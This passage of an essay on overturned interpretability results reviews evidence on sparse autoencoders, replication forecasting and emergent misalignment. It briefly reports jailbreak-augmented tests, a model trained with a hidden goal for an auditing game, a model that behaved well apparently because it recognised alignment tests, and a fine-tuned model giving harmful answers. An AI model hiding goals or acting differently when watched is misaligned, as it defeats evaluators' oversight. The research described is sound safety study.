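Much the same happened when they used SAEs to find faults in datasets. One latent picked out ungrammatical sentences that a well-known dataset had labeled as grammatical. Another responded to punctuation, which led the team to notice that AI-written texts in a different dataset tended to end with a period and human-written ones with a space. The team later found that logistic regression could also lead them to both faults, and wrote that their first conclusions in favor of SAEs "were later overturned when proper baselines were considered". SAEs kept one advantage, which was that the grammar latent was considerably more accurate than the ordinary probe on the mislabeled sentences.

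Smith and colleagues chose a single task, detecting harmful intent in requests to a chatbot, and tested it more thoroughly. They made the task harder with jailbreaks, which are additions to a prompt that trick a model into answering a harmful request. A request still counted as harmful even if the jailbreak worked. They also turned harmful-looking text into innocent requests, for example by asking how many words it contained.

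The probes were trained on some of these tricks and tested on others. For example, the training data included a jailbreak in which the model is asked to play a role in a television show, while the final test used one in which it is asked to act as an "evil confidant". The team expected SAE probes to do well on the new tricks, because a probe that relies on a few meaningful latents should have less opportunity to learn superficial patterns.

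Instead, an ordinary linear probe generalized better, scoring a perfect 1.0 on the familiar tricks and 0.999 on the new ones. No single latent could fit even the training data. A probe using about 20 latents nearly matched the linear probe on familiar tricks but did distinctly worse on new ones. Retraining the SAEs on chatbot conversations closed only about half the gap.

The team also trained linear probes on the activations as reconstructed by the SAE. These probes lost only about 0.002 on familiar tricks, but 0.04 to 0.05 on new ones. The SAE had apparently discarded some of the information that a probe needs to work on new tricks.

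Smith and colleagues were unsure what to conclude. The SAE may have learned the model's concepts badly, or harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE would have struggled. The result made them doubt both the SAEs and their original argument for why SAEs should win. The comparison was also slightly unfair to SAEs, because the team used them to find and remove formatting differences between harmful and harmless requests, which helped the linear probe too.

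Researchers could have run either of these tests as soon as SAEs for large models were available. But a reader could not have predicted the results with much confidence, since the people who ran the tests expected SAEs to do better.

### Steering

SAEs might be worse than probes at detecting concepts and still be the best way to control a model. Anthropic describes steering as adding a constant amount of a latent's direction to the model's activations, which changes what the model writes. A few published examples, even striking ones, don't show how steering compares with simply asking the model to write about something.

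Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AXBENCH*, made that comparison with 500 concepts at each of four locations in two Gemma models. The concepts came from the labels of existing SAE latents, so every concept had a latent that supposedly matched it. For detection, the researchers tested how well each method distinguished passages containing the concept from passages without it. For steering, they used each method to push the model toward the concept while it responded to ordinary instructions. Another language model gave each response 0, 1 or 2 points each for including the concept, following the instruction and fluency.

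The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three, which drops sharply if any of them is low. A response with scores of 2, 2 and 1 gets 1.5, while one with scores of 2, 2 and 0 gets 0. A model that repeats "Golden Gate Bridge" and ignores the question therefore fails.

| Method | Detection (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Asking in the prompt | 0.929 | 0.894 |
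| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE latent, chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent, chosen using labeled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | not tested |

Difference in means is very simple. The researcher averages the activations for passages with the concept and for passages without it, then subtracts one average from the other. This method beat SAEs at both tasks, and plain prompting did far better than either at steering.

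The table is less damaging to SAEs than it first appears. SAEs did better than linear probes at steering, so probes are not the stronger baseline for every task. At detection, the SAE score rose from 0.695 to 0.917 when Wu and colleagues used labeled examples to choose the latent. Much of the problem was therefore in matching latents to concepts. The researchers partly blame the automated labels, which often describe particular words and miss broader ideas. Even so, 0.917 is hardly better than the score from counting words, a baseline that doesn't look inside the model and that a student could have suggested without knowing anything about SAEs.

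### Why Google DeepMind's team moved on

Soon afterwards, Smith and colleagues announced that their team was giving fundamental SAE research lower priority. They said that their own results on harmful intent were disheartening but would not have been enough to make them change direction. A failure on one task might only mean that the task was a poor fit for SAEs.

The number of weak results persuaded the team. Kantamneni and colleagues had found little benefit from SAEs in probing, Wu and colleagues had found little in steering, and a third group had found that SAEs did worse than baselines at making a model forget dangerous biological knowledge. SAEs also had known technical flaws, such as some latents failing to respond in cases their labels should have covered. The successes that included a proper baseline were mostly in narrow or artificial settings, such as the work on regular expressions.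 The team argued that if SAEs were a big step forward, it should not have been so hard to find realistic tasks where they beat the alternatives.

This kind of judgment is hard to practice on a single paper. A student reading about the Arabic latent in 2023 had no good reason to dismiss SAEs, and it made sense for one with access to a large model to try them. By the end of 2024, the same student could have counted the papers in which an SAE beat a strong baseline at something useful, and found very few despite all the work on SAEs. Some researchers still objected that probing was the wrong way to judge SAEs.

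## Whether the verdict on sparse autoencoders is settled

Marks, one of the researchers who objected, debated Nanda on X and later copied the exchange into the comments on Google DeepMind's post. They disagreed about what it means for an SAE to perform worse than a linear probe, though neither questioned the measurements. A teacher needs a view on that disagreement before telling students that SAEs failed.

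### What a lost comparison counts against

Marks thinks that even if an SAE perfectly split a model's activations into concepts people understand, a probe restricted to a few of those latents might generalize no better than an ordinary probe. On this view, Google DeepMind tested the idea that a classifier generalizes better when it depends on only a few sensible concepts. If that idea is wrong, it is wrong for any method of finding concepts, so the result is weak evidence about how well SAEs find them.

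Marks would accept a test in which a person reads the labels of the latents and decides which ones a classifier may use. Marks and colleagues had run such a test on a classifier that relied on gender when predicting people's professions from short biographies. They removed the latents that seemed to be about gender, without needing any labeled examples that separated gender from profession. Deleting gendered words from the biographies later turned out to work well too. Marks admits that the task was easier than expected and is now less confident that the method would work on harder cases, but still thinks that almost no other technique could attempt this kind of problem. Another commenter doubted that the problem would come up much, because researchers could usually put the same effort into collecting better data.

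When a simple method matches an SAE, the SAE's earlier success becomes less impressive, but Marks sees a second possible lesson: interpretability as a whole may be less necessary than people thought. How much each lesson applies depends on whether using the baseline is itself interpretability. Researchers who inspect a linear probe to find a fault in a dataset are arguably doing interpretability too, so the credit mostly shifts from SAEs to probes. If they use the probe only to sort requests into harmful and harmless, they aren't trying to understand anything, and Marks counts the probe's success against interpretability in general.

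Nanda replied that the harmful-intent result was only one of many disappointments behind the team's decision, though an emotionally prominent one. Nanda also argued that the test was fair because if people justify SAEs by their practical value, SAEs should help with tasks that matter, such as detecting harmful intent. Nanda would have been happy with an SAE probe that nearly matched the linear probe, but the gap was large. Members of the team disagreed about how much weight the result deserved.

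Much of the disagreement comes from what each person had hoped SAEs would do. Marks had treated them as a fancy clustering tool with some connection to the model's mechanisms, and thinks that if interpretability is ever going to be useful, a vague and approximate version should be useful already. Someone with those expectations has fairly little reason to change their mind, but Marks accepts that people who wanted a complete and accurate account of a model's computation have much more.

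### Finding a hidden goal

Some of the best evidence for SAEs comes from an auditing game that Marks and colleagues ran in 2025. They trained a model to have a hidden goal, then asked researchers who didn't know the goal to find it, and SAEs helped them do so. Finding a hidden goal is a proper downstream task, and unlike detecting harmful requests, it requires researchers to search without knowing what to look for.

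But semantic search also did well, and it retrieves documents whose meaning is close to a query without using the model's activations. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Google DeepMind, December 2025) suggests this was because the auditors' dataset included the documents used to plant the goal, which were obviously suspicious once found. Some of the solutions therefore amounted to an elaborate semantic search, which might not work on a model that had picked up a bad goal by accident.

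Marks takes the success of semantic search almost entirely as a lesson about interpretability in general, because it showed that understanding training data without looking inside the model is easier than people had realized. Someone less sympathetic could count it as one more baseline that SAEs failed to beat. Either way, the game is good evidence that SAEs can help uncover a hidden goal, but poor evidence that they are necessary. Leaving the planted documents out of the dataset would make the test harder and more informative.

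### Steering with better-chosen latents

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, challenged the finding of Wu and colleagues that SAEs steer models poorly. They suspected that the fault lay in the choice and labeling of latents, so they replaced the automated labels with topics that people had assigned:

1. They collected posts from eleven Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their questions with topics such as "baseball".
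2. For each latent, they measured the share of a post's tokens on which it was active, and checked how well this predicted each tag.
3. They dropped latents that seemed to have little influence on the model's output and kept the 50 best-matched pairs of latent and tag.
4. They tuned the strength of the steering separately for each pair, whereas Wu and colleagues had used one strength for every latent.

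On several forums, the chosen latents steered about as well as LoRA, a common way of fine-tuning a model by training a small set of added weights. Prompting, the simplest baseline, did better than both.

A student should be able to spot a weakness in the comparison with LoRA. Jørgensen and Hansen took the LoRA score from the earlier paper, where LoRA had to steer toward different concepts. Their tags were probably easier for a model to understand, since prompting also scored higher with them. LoRA might have improved too, but they didn't rerun it. Better evidence is that their chosen latents beat randomly chosen ones even when both kept their old automated labels. So the choice of latent matters, and the 2025 result probably made SAEs look worse at steering than they can be.

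Also, keeping only the 50 best pairs shows that an SAE contains some latents that steer well, but not whether it has a good one for a particular concept, which is what someone steering toward that concept needs to know. When Wu and colleagues used labeled examples to find the best latent for a given concept, detection improved greatly but steering didn't improve at all. Jørgensen and Hansen themselves describe steering as "controlled damage" to the model and recommend it more for research than for products.

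### Known features and random directions

Researchers can test an SAE against a known answer by making artificial activations out of directions they have chosen and checking whether the SAE finds those directions. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) used 3,200 directions in a 100-dimensional space. In the simplest version, each direction had a probability of 0.00625 of being active, so about 20 were active at a time (3,200 × 0.00625). The researchers gave the SAEs 3,200 latents and the correct level of sparsity, which is more guidance than anyone has with a real model.

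Three of the four SAE designs explained about 67 percent of the variation in the activations but found almost none of the 3,200 directions; one of them found 3. The fourth, TopK, which keeps a fixed number of latents active for each input, found 99.9 percent. In a more realistic version, where some directions were far more common than others, all four designs explained 71 percent of the variation, but TopK found 43 percent of the directions. The other three found 7 to 9 percent, nearly all of them among the most common.

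This is strong evidence that good reconstruction doesn't show that an SAE has found the right features. The recovery rates are harder to interpret because they depend so much on the set-up. The figure of 7 to 9 percent applies only to three designs on one kind of synthetic data. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, cites another artificial test in which TopK's recovery fell from 98.4 to 23.4 percent when it kept 50 latents active instead of 20.

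Korznikov and colleagues then used real language models to compare ordinary SAEs with versions that had little chance to learn. One version froze the latents' directions at their random starting values. Another froze the encoder weights at their random starting values, so each latent responded to a random pattern. A looser version let the directions move but kept each one's cosine similarity with its starting direction at 0.8 or higher (1 means the same direction and 0 means at right angles).

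The looser version did nearly as well as ordinary SAEs on every test. Its latents received an average interpretability rating of 0.88, against 0.90, and it was at least as good for editing facts the model stated, such as which country Paris is in. But it was much less random than it sounds. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point *r* can be written as

*d* = 0.8*r* + 0.6*u*

where *u* is any direction at right angles to *r*, and training is free to choose it. The activations in the main experiment had 2,304 dimensions, and two random directions in a space that large typically have a similarity of about 1/√2304, or 0.02. A learned component of 0.6 is thirty times that, so these latents had plenty of room to learn.

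The fully random directions are a better test, and they did worse on most measures. Reconstruction fell from 0.85 to 0.58, and the editing score fell from a little over 0.7 to about 0.6. But random directions scored 0.70, the same as trained ones, on the test of how well a single latent could detect a concept. Among more than 70,000 latents, some will match almost any concept by chance. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the usual tests can't establish that an SAE has learned meaningful features, but say that this is "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm".

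### Whether the benchmarks can tell

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) examines the measures in SAEBench, the standard collection of tests for SAEs. A useful measure should give nearly the same score when run twice on the same SAE, rise as the SAE trains, and agree with the known truth on artificial data.

Two of the measures did so badly that Chanin recommends dropping them. One is based on Marks and colleagues' gender-removal method. On artificial data, Chanin built a perfect SAE by giving it the correct features, and the gender-removal measure ranked it below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. With some settings, scores on both measures fell as training went on, which would mean that an untrained SAE was better than a trained one.

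The most reliable measure came from the 113 probing datasets that Kantamneni and colleagues had assembled, but even it separated variants of the same design poorly. Chanin trained four such variants three times each, changing only the random seed, and on several measures a different variant scored best with each seed. A researcher who ran the benchmark once would therefore be picking the best variant mostly by luck.

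These findings weaken the case that newer SAEs are better than older ones, and mean researchers may have overlooked real improvements. The findings cast much less doubt on the negative results of 2025, which came mostly from practical tasks.

### The turn to pragmatic interpretability

By December 2025, Nanda's team at Google DeepMind had moved from criticizing SAEs to criticizing how it had studied them. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced that the team no longer aimed to reverse-engineer networks completely. Instead, the team would work on proxy tasks, measurable stand-ins for a more distant safety goal, and try the simplest methods first. It had spent much of 2024 on SAEs, and later thought it had learned little in the first six months about whether they could make any activation interpretable, because it had been tracking reconstruction and sparsity.

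Its main example came from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved perfectly on a set of alignment tests, apparently because it could tell that they were tests. When researchers subtracted a direction associated with being tested from the model's activations, it misbehaved about 8 percent of the time. The best direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did not produce a better one. In 2024 the Google DeepMind team would have predicted that SAEs would make this sort of steering easier.

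Google DeepMind still called SAEs a powerful tool for discovering things that nobody was looking for. In one project on why models make up facts, researchers came across latents that respond to people and things the model knows about. Turning these latents up or down could make the model invent an answer or claim not to know the answer to an easy question. For concepts that researchers can already name, the team recommends building a dataset instead of using an SAE. It gave SAEs lower priority because they didn't seem useful enough to justify the work the field was putting into them. Someone could accept all the evidence and still disagree with that judgment about how to spend researchers' time.

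Gao (2025), in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, argues that fully understanding networks is still worth attempting, because safety methods are likely to break on future systems if nobody knows why they work. Gao compares this understanding to a debugger, which can show a programmer several wrong assumptions at once, while testing from outside reveals only a little at a time. Gao's main example of progress comes from small models that researchers trained from scratch to have simpler internal circuits, so it supports the larger ambition but isn't evidence that SAEs can achieve it. One commenter replied that complete human understanding of a large model is probably impossible, because the model contains more detail than a person can take in.

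The essay *the pragmatic interpretability trap* objects to judging interpretability methods, which take more resources to use, against methods that aren't designed to explain anything. It argues that the work that survives is then whatever performs best on the task, whether or not it produced any understanding. This is a reasonable complaint about how a field chooses its goals. But someone who rejects practical tasks needs another way to tell whether an SAE has produced understanding, and the results from Korznikov and colleagues and from Chanin suggest that the usual alternatives aren't good enough yet.

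### How laboratories use SAEs now

Anthropic has kept using SAEs as one tool among several. In its February 2026 safety assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic listed SAE latents among the practical tools it had tried for investigating the model's behavior. It used SAEs again that spring for Claude Mythos Preview, together with directions for emotions and a tool that describes activations in words.

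SAEs are awkward for this work because they treat each token separately. Even a short conversation can produce thousands of active latents, many of which track grammar or particular words and have nothing to do with safety. One possible successor keeps the encoder and decoder but uses ordinary language between them. One model describes an activation in words, and another tries to rebuild it from the description. Anthropic's researchers used this method on Claude Opus 4.6 and used other techniques to check what they found. The checks are necessary because the training rewards accurate reconstruction and doesn't directly reward true descriptions.

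Google DeepMind hasn't abandoned SAEs entirely either. Three weeks after announcing its change of direction, it released Gemma Scope 2, the successor to its public collection of SAEs.

### Which claim a teacher can call overturned

"Do SAEs work?" is too vague to have a settled answer. Lamsiyah and colleagues divide it into four questions:

- **Recoverability:** does the SAE find the features that are really there?
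- **Semantic interpretability:** does a latent's description correctly predict when the latent will be active, or what it will do?
- **Mechanistic faithfulness:** does the explanation describe a computation that the model actually performs?
- **Behavioral utility:** does the SAE help with a task?

A good answer to one of these questions doesn't guarantee a good answer to the others. Jørgensen and Hansen suggest that successful steering could confirm what a latent represents. But Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a case in which an edit changed a model's answer by opening a route that the model hadn't been using, so the edit's success was misleading about how the model normally reached its answer.

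Even the usefulness of SAEs depends on the task. One group used an SAE to remove information about language from a text's representation, which improved search across several languages. Another group tried to make a model answer in a chosen language, and SAEs scored 42.3 while a simple difference in means scored 84.5. The two methods worked on different layers, which may explain part of the gap.

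The evidence up to December 2026 supports different verdicts on different claims:

| Claim | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Existing SAEs give a complete list of a model's true concepts | Overturned | Poor recovery on artificial data, missing concepts, and no sign that the remaining errors will disappear |
| SAE probes generally beat ordinary probes at detecting known concepts | Overturned for the SAEs tested | Kantamneni and colleagues found no average benefit on 113 datasets, and Smith and colleagues found worse results on harmful requests |
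| SAEs steer better than prompting | Not supported | Prompting won for both Wu and colleagues and Jørgensen and Hansen |
| Well-chosen latents steer about as well as fine-tuning | Disputed | The fine-tuning score came from a test with different concepts |
| Trained SAEs find real features in language models | Open | Korznikov and colleagues and Chanin found that common measures can't settle it |
| SAEs help researchers discover things they weren't looking for | Supported, but their advantage is disputed | They helped to find a hidden goal, and so did semantic search |

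SAEs can appear in a class on overturned results if the teacher presents a specific claim about them as overturned, not the whole method. The probing claim is the best one to use because it has a clear baseline and students can check it. The teacher should still say that SAEs "generally" do worse than the baseline, since Google DeepMind mentions a study in which they seemed better for detecting personal information, although they did worse when the text was only in English.

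A teacher could say: "In 2023 and 2024, many researchers hoped that SAEs would reveal a model's own concepts. By March 2025, tests had shown that probes using the available SAEs were usually no better than ordinary probes at detecting concepts people could already name. As of December 2026, researchers still disagree about how much SAEs help when nobody knows which concepts to look for." The shorter summary "SAEs don't work" is false, and "SAEs failed to live up to the hype" is too vague for students to check.

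## Whether warning signs separate failures from results that held up

A warning sign is useful only if it is more common in results that fail than in results that hold up, and a class can't establish that by studying only two failures, CCS and SAEs. A careful reader could have found reasons to doubt both at the time, but anyone determined enough can find reasons to doubt almost any paper, including ones that turn out to be right.

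### How much one sign should change a reader's mind

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that 40 of every 100 results in a field eventually fail, and that a certain warning sign appears in 80 percent of the failures and 50 percent of the results that hold up:

| | Sign present | Sign absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed | 32 | 8 | 40 |
| Held up | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| **Total** | **62** | **38** | **100** |

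Of the 62 results with this sign, 32 failed, so seeing it raises the chance of failure from 40 percent to about 52 percent. Its absence is more informative, because only 8 of the 38 results without it failed, or 21 percent. A student who studied only the failures would think the sign more useful than it is, since four out of five failures had it.

The strength of a sign is its rate among failures divided by its rate among successes, here 80/50, or 1.6. Multiplying the original odds of failure by this ratio gives the new odds. The original odds are 40 to 60, or 0.67, and 0.67 × 1.6 = 1.07, which is the same 52 percent chance of failure. If the sign appeared in only 10 percent of successes, the ratio would be 8 and the chance of failure would rise to 84 percent.

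Two independent signs, each with a ratio of 1.6, would raise the chance of failure to 63 percent. But signs are seldom independent. A rushed paper may lack both a good baseline and a second dataset, and a reader who treats these as separate reasons for doubt is partly counting the rush twice.

The overall failure rate matters too. In a field where 10 percent of results fail, the original sign would raise the chance of failure to only 15 percent. I don't know of any measurement of how many alignment results fail, or of how often any given warning sign appears in results that hold up.

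### Forecasting which findings will replicate

Social scientists have better data because they have repeated hundreds of published studies to see whether the findings hold up. If people can predict whether a finding will hold up after reading the original paper, the paper must contain some visible signs.

*Predicting replicability* (Gordon, Viganola and colleagues, 2021) pooled forecasts for 103 findings from four replication projects in psychology, economics and other social sciences. The forecasters, mostly academics, had links to the original papers and details of the planned replications. In a survey, they estimated the probability that each finding would replicate. They then traded in a prediction market where a contract paid one token if the finding replicated and nothing otherwise, so a price of 0.8 meant a forecast of roughly 80 percent. The markets predicted 73 percent of the outcomes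 correctly and the averaged survey answers 66 percent.

For comparison, predicting that every finding would fail would have scored about 51 percent, since about half of them replicated. Forecasters did less well against this kind of baseline in some of the individual projects. In economics, they were right about 11 of 18 findings, the same score as predicting that every finding would replicate. In one psychology project, 25 of 40 findings failed, so predicting failure every time would have scored 63 percent, compared with 58 percent for the survey and 70 percent for the market. Overall, the forecasters were too trusting. The markets expected 63 percent of findings to replicate, and 49 percent did.

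Forecasters were also too optimistic about 28 classic psychology findings that students in Hong Kong tried to replicate. In *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes*, Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues (2026) report that traders in the prediction market expected 70 percent to replicate and 57 percent did. The correlation between forecasts and outcomes was 0.43 for the market and 0.26 for the survey, and the margin of error for the survey's correlation included zero.

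The largest recent effort is SCORE, a program funded by DARPA, the US military's research agency. Its organizers hoped that AI systems could learn the signs of an unreliable paper. According to The New York Times (2026), the AI predictions were better than chance but not yet reliable, while human experts were right about three quarters of the time on 132 replications. In *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science papers*, Mody and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of collecting human forecasts on 37 of the replications. Prediction markets were right 73 percent of the time, and structured discussion groups 68 percent.

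Statistical models trained on earlier replications are a simpler approach and do about as well. The models in *Predicting the replicability of social science lab experiments* (Altmejd, Dreber and colleagues, 2019) correctly predicted 71 percent of the outcomes in a new project.

So papers do contain visible warning signs, but even the combined judgment of many experts is only moderately strong evidence, and a student with a checklist shouldn't expect to do better. If forecasters are right 73 percent of the time about failures and successes alike, they predict failure about 2.7 times as often (73/27) for findings that fail as for findings that hold up. In the invented field, a prediction that a finding will fail would raise its estimated chance of failure from 40 percent to 64.

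Non-experts can recognize some of the warning signs. In *Laypeople Can Predict Which Social-Science Studies Will Be Replicated Successfully*, Hoogeveen, Sarafoglou and Wagenmakers (2020) asked 233 people without a doctorate in psychology whether 27 prominent findings would replicate. The participants were right 59 percent of the time, and 67 percent when they also learned how strong the original evidence was. The researchers concluded that counterintuitive findings were the least likely to replicate, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *It Doesn't Take a Scientist To See Through Implausible Research*.

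### Which features go with replication

Forecasts show that people notice something, but don't identify what it is. *Eleven years of student replication projects* (Boyce, Mathur and Frank, 2023) looked for particular features in 176 replications from a graduate methods course at Stanford. Each student chose a published experiment and repeated it within ten weeks, usually online and on a small budget. The average success score was 49 percent.

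One warning sign was the use of only a single example of each condition, such as one guilt-inducing story and one neutral story. Studies that did this had an average success score of 36 percent, against 59 percent for studies with several examples. If we treat those averages as success rates, about 55 percent of failures and 33 percent of successes used a single example. The ratio is 1.7, almost the same as in the invented example, and knowing that a study used a single example raises its estimated chance of failure from 51 percent to 64 percent.

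Replications also succeeded more often when the original effect was large and when each participant experienced every condition. Sample size, which many readers check first, had no clear relationship with success. *Challenging the N-Heuristic* likewise concludes from larger projects that effect size predicts replication and sample size does not. Many features occurred together, so Boyce and colleagues could not precisely estimate how much each one mattered. Some original studies had visible problems before they were replicated, such as rules for excluding participants that looked like afterthoughts, but the students generally expected their replications to succeed.

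Some of this carries over to alignment. Testing on one dataset or with one prompt wording is like running a psychology study with one story. But *A metric of knowledge as information compression reflects reproducibility predictions*, which is about biomedical experiments, warns that the known predictors explain only a modest part of the variation and may not work in other fields. In machine learning, large effects may even be less likely to hold up. In McGreivy and Hakim's review of fluid-flow papers, the biggest improvements tended to come from unfair comparisons.

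The larger problem is that replication tests whether an effect recurs, and the CCS effect does recur on ordinary prompts. A prediction market on whether CCS would replicate should have given it a high price, but that price would not have revealed that CCS can pick out an irrelevant word, such as "banana", inserted into the prompts. The forecasting studies are most relevant when the original measurement was wrong, which was not the main problem with CCS or SAEs.

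Even in social science, whether a result "held up" depends on the test. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner et al., 2026), the main replication paper from SCORE, reports attempts to repeat claims from 164 papers. The success rate was 49 percent by the usual standard, a statistically significant effect in the same direction, but ranged from 29 to 75 percent across thirteen reasonable standards.

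### Predicting the results of AI experiments

Forecasts about AI experiments are closer to the question researchers asked about SAE probes, which was whether one method would beat another. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) showed 25 specialists in language processing pairs of ideas for the same goal, such as two ways of jailbreaking a model, and asked which idea had scored better on a set of benchmarks. Five specialists voted on each of the 45 pairs, and the majority was right 48.9 percent of the time, no better than chance.

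With only 45 pairs, the margin of error is about 15 points either way, so these experts may have had some skill. The most accurate people on each topic together scored 60 percent, but Wen and colleagues identified them from their scores on the same pairs. The experts were often misled when the less effective idea was more mathematically complex. GPT-4.1 did no better than chance without extra training, but after training on 6,000 earlier pairs it scored 64.4 percent on the same 45 pairs and 77 percent on a larger test.

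This test is an imperfect measure of taste because its correct answers came from the results that papers reported. If a paper compared its new method with a badly tuned baseline, the test would still count the new method as the winner. Someone could score well by predicting what papers report and still be fooled by an unfair comparison. Wen and colleagues partly addressed this by testing their system on 35 ideas from unpublished projects that other researchers had carried out, and it scored 63.6 percent.

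Newer models do better on a different test without special training. Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, had AI models propose changes to working programs for eight machine learning competitions, then ran the changed programs. Five models saw each original program, its score and the proposed change, and predicted the new score. The best, Claude Opus 5.5, correctly predicted whether the score would rise or fall for 82 percent of 269 changes. It was less accurate about the size of the change, and its predictions accounted for about half the variation in outcomes. All five models underestimated large changes in score.

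These results suggest that people and models could learn to forecast some of the comparisons that matter in alignment, such as whether an SAE probe will beat logistic regression. They apply less well to the question of what a probe has detected, because competition entries are judged by a score and nobody has such a score for whether a direction in a model's activations represents truth.

### A comparison case: emergent misalignment

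In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on examples of insecure code. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, such as suggesting violence as a way to make money quickly. The team called this emergent misalignment, and many other researchers soon began studying it.

A student who had just studied CCS and SAEs would have had many reasons to doubt Betley and colleagues' result. It was very surprising, and the examples were likely to attract headlines. The best-known measurement used only eight questions, which Betley and colleagues had selected because the answers were interesting. Schreiber and Goldstein point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) that the misalignment rate was 20 percent on those questions but only 6 percent on 48 questions chosen in advance. Another AI model judged which answers were misaligned, using cutoffs that affect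 the rate.

The student could then have asked the questions that expose the weaknesses of CCS and SAEs.

Betley and colleagues had a good baseline. They trained another copy of the model on secure code, and it did not become broadly misaligned, so the effect didn't come simply from training the model on more code. This control plays the same role as an untrained probe for CCS or a random network for an SAE.

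**Could something else explain the measurement?** Training might have made the model less capable, so that some of its bad answers were mistakes. Or it might have removed the model's inhibitions. *Replicating the Emergent Misalignment model suggests it is unfiltered, not unaligned* argues for the second explanation, partly because another AI model judged the insecure-code model's answers much more likely to have come from a human than the original model's. Either explanation would change what the bad answers mean, but the model would still have given them.

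**Does it happen elsewhere?** A reader in 2025 had limited evidence on this, and later results are mixed. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, then trained twelve open models on insecure code, twice each with different random seeds. Only two, both very large, became misaligned both times, and three more became misaligned once. In most of the affected runs, the model had learned at least 90 percent of the coding task before the misalignment appeared, so stopping training early would have prevented it.

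Insecure code seems to be a relatively weak trigger. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, trained eight open models on thirteen datasets that other researchers had used to cause the effect. For twelve of the datasets, they also trained a matching control on the same prompts with good answers. They tested the models on about 3,200 items, left out questions too close to the training topic, and checked whether the models had become less capable. The controls showed almost no misalignment. Models with the same overall rate of misalignment could misbehave in very different ways, and the single number in most papers doesn't capture those differences.

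The standard questions can also miss the effect. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) trained a DeepSeek model on insecure code mixed with harmless data. The model seemed fine on the standard questions but gave misaligned answers when its instructions mentioned coding.

The claim that training on narrow, harmful data can cause broad misbehavior has therefore held up, although the effect is less universal than the first examples suggested. The explanation for the effect has not held up. Two popular accounts are that the model takes on an evil persona and that different kinds of bad data all push the model in the same internal direction. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) dispute both in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*. They found that models misbehaved most on prompts resembling the training data, and that rewriting the same content in a different format, such as turning medical advice into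 code, roughly halved the effect. Removing the "misalignment direction" found in a model trained on insecure code made a model trained on bad medical advice misbehave more.

A follow-up also shows how easily a missing control can mislead people in this area. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reproduced emergent misalignment with risky financial advice. Just 40 examples of good advice seemed to cure it and to make the model resistant to further bad advice. Then they noticed that the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When they matched the lengths, the resistance disappeared. Emergent misalignment itself held up under their controls, unlike the more exciting claim about curing it.

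Emergent misalignment shares several warning signs with the two main cases, including surprise, selected examples and a rush of interest. It differs in two ways that a reader could have seen at publication. It had a control that could have ruled the effect out, and its main claim stayed close to the measurement, since Betley and colleagues measured harmful answers and claimed only that the model gave them. By contrast, Burns and colleagues measured accuracy on questions people can answer, but the excitement was about questions people can't answer. SAE researchers measured reconstruction and readable labels, but many of them hoped to find the model's true concepts.

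This second difference is plausible, but it comes from three cases whose outcomes were already known, and hindsight bias makes such patterns easy to find. A fair test would take alignment papers from a single year, have people who don't know the outcomes record each paper's warning signs, and compare the papers that held up with those that didn't.

### Ranking the warning signs

Until someone runs that test, any ranking of warning signs for alignment research is partly a judgment. This one gives more weight to evidence from machine learning than to evidence from psychology, even though the psychology evidence is stronger. A missing baseline comes first because it leaves a paper's main claim untested, whether or not missing baselines predict failure across papers in general. Small samples come last because replication studies found little sign that they matter, although a tiny sample can still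 make an individual result too uncertain to use.

| Rank | Warning sign | Visible at publication? | Evidence that it separates failures from successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No strong baseline or control | Yes, usually from the results table | Moderate. Stronger baselines won 7 of 10 reruns in McGreivy and Hakim's review, and many SAE gains disappeared the same way. Emergent misalignment had a good control. No one has counted how often successful papers lack one. |
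| 2 | The claim goes far beyond the measurement | Yes, but the reader has to compare the two | Suggestive. It fits CCS and SAEs but not the main claim about emergent misalignment. |
| 3 | Small effect or weak statistical evidence | Yes | Good in psychology, untested in alignment. Very large gains can also be suspicious in machine learning. |
| 4 | Only one dataset, prompt or set of examples | Yes | Moderate in psychology, with a ratio of about 1.7 in Boyce and colleagues' data. Emergent misalignment became known through eight questions and held up. |
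| 5 | Surprising result | Yes | Some in psychology, where laypeople's sense of what was plausible beat chance. Emergent misalignment is a counterexample. |
| 6 | Examples chosen after seeing the results | Only if the researchers say so | Weak. In emergent misalignment, it exaggerated the size of a real effect. |
| 7 | Unclear which part of a method matters | Yes | Weak. The 2012 ImageNet paper had this flaw and was a breakthrough. |
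| 8 | A lot of excitement | Partly, since most of it comes later | None measured. CCS, SAEs and emergent misalignment all attracted it. |
| 9 | Small sample | Yes | Little or none in the psychology replications, untested in alignment. |

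## Whether people learn from other people's errors

The experiments that come closest to testing a class on overturned results were done in firefighter and manager training and in mathematics and medical classes. Teaching with errors worked better in most of them, but the benefit ranged from large to almost nothing.

### Stories about failure

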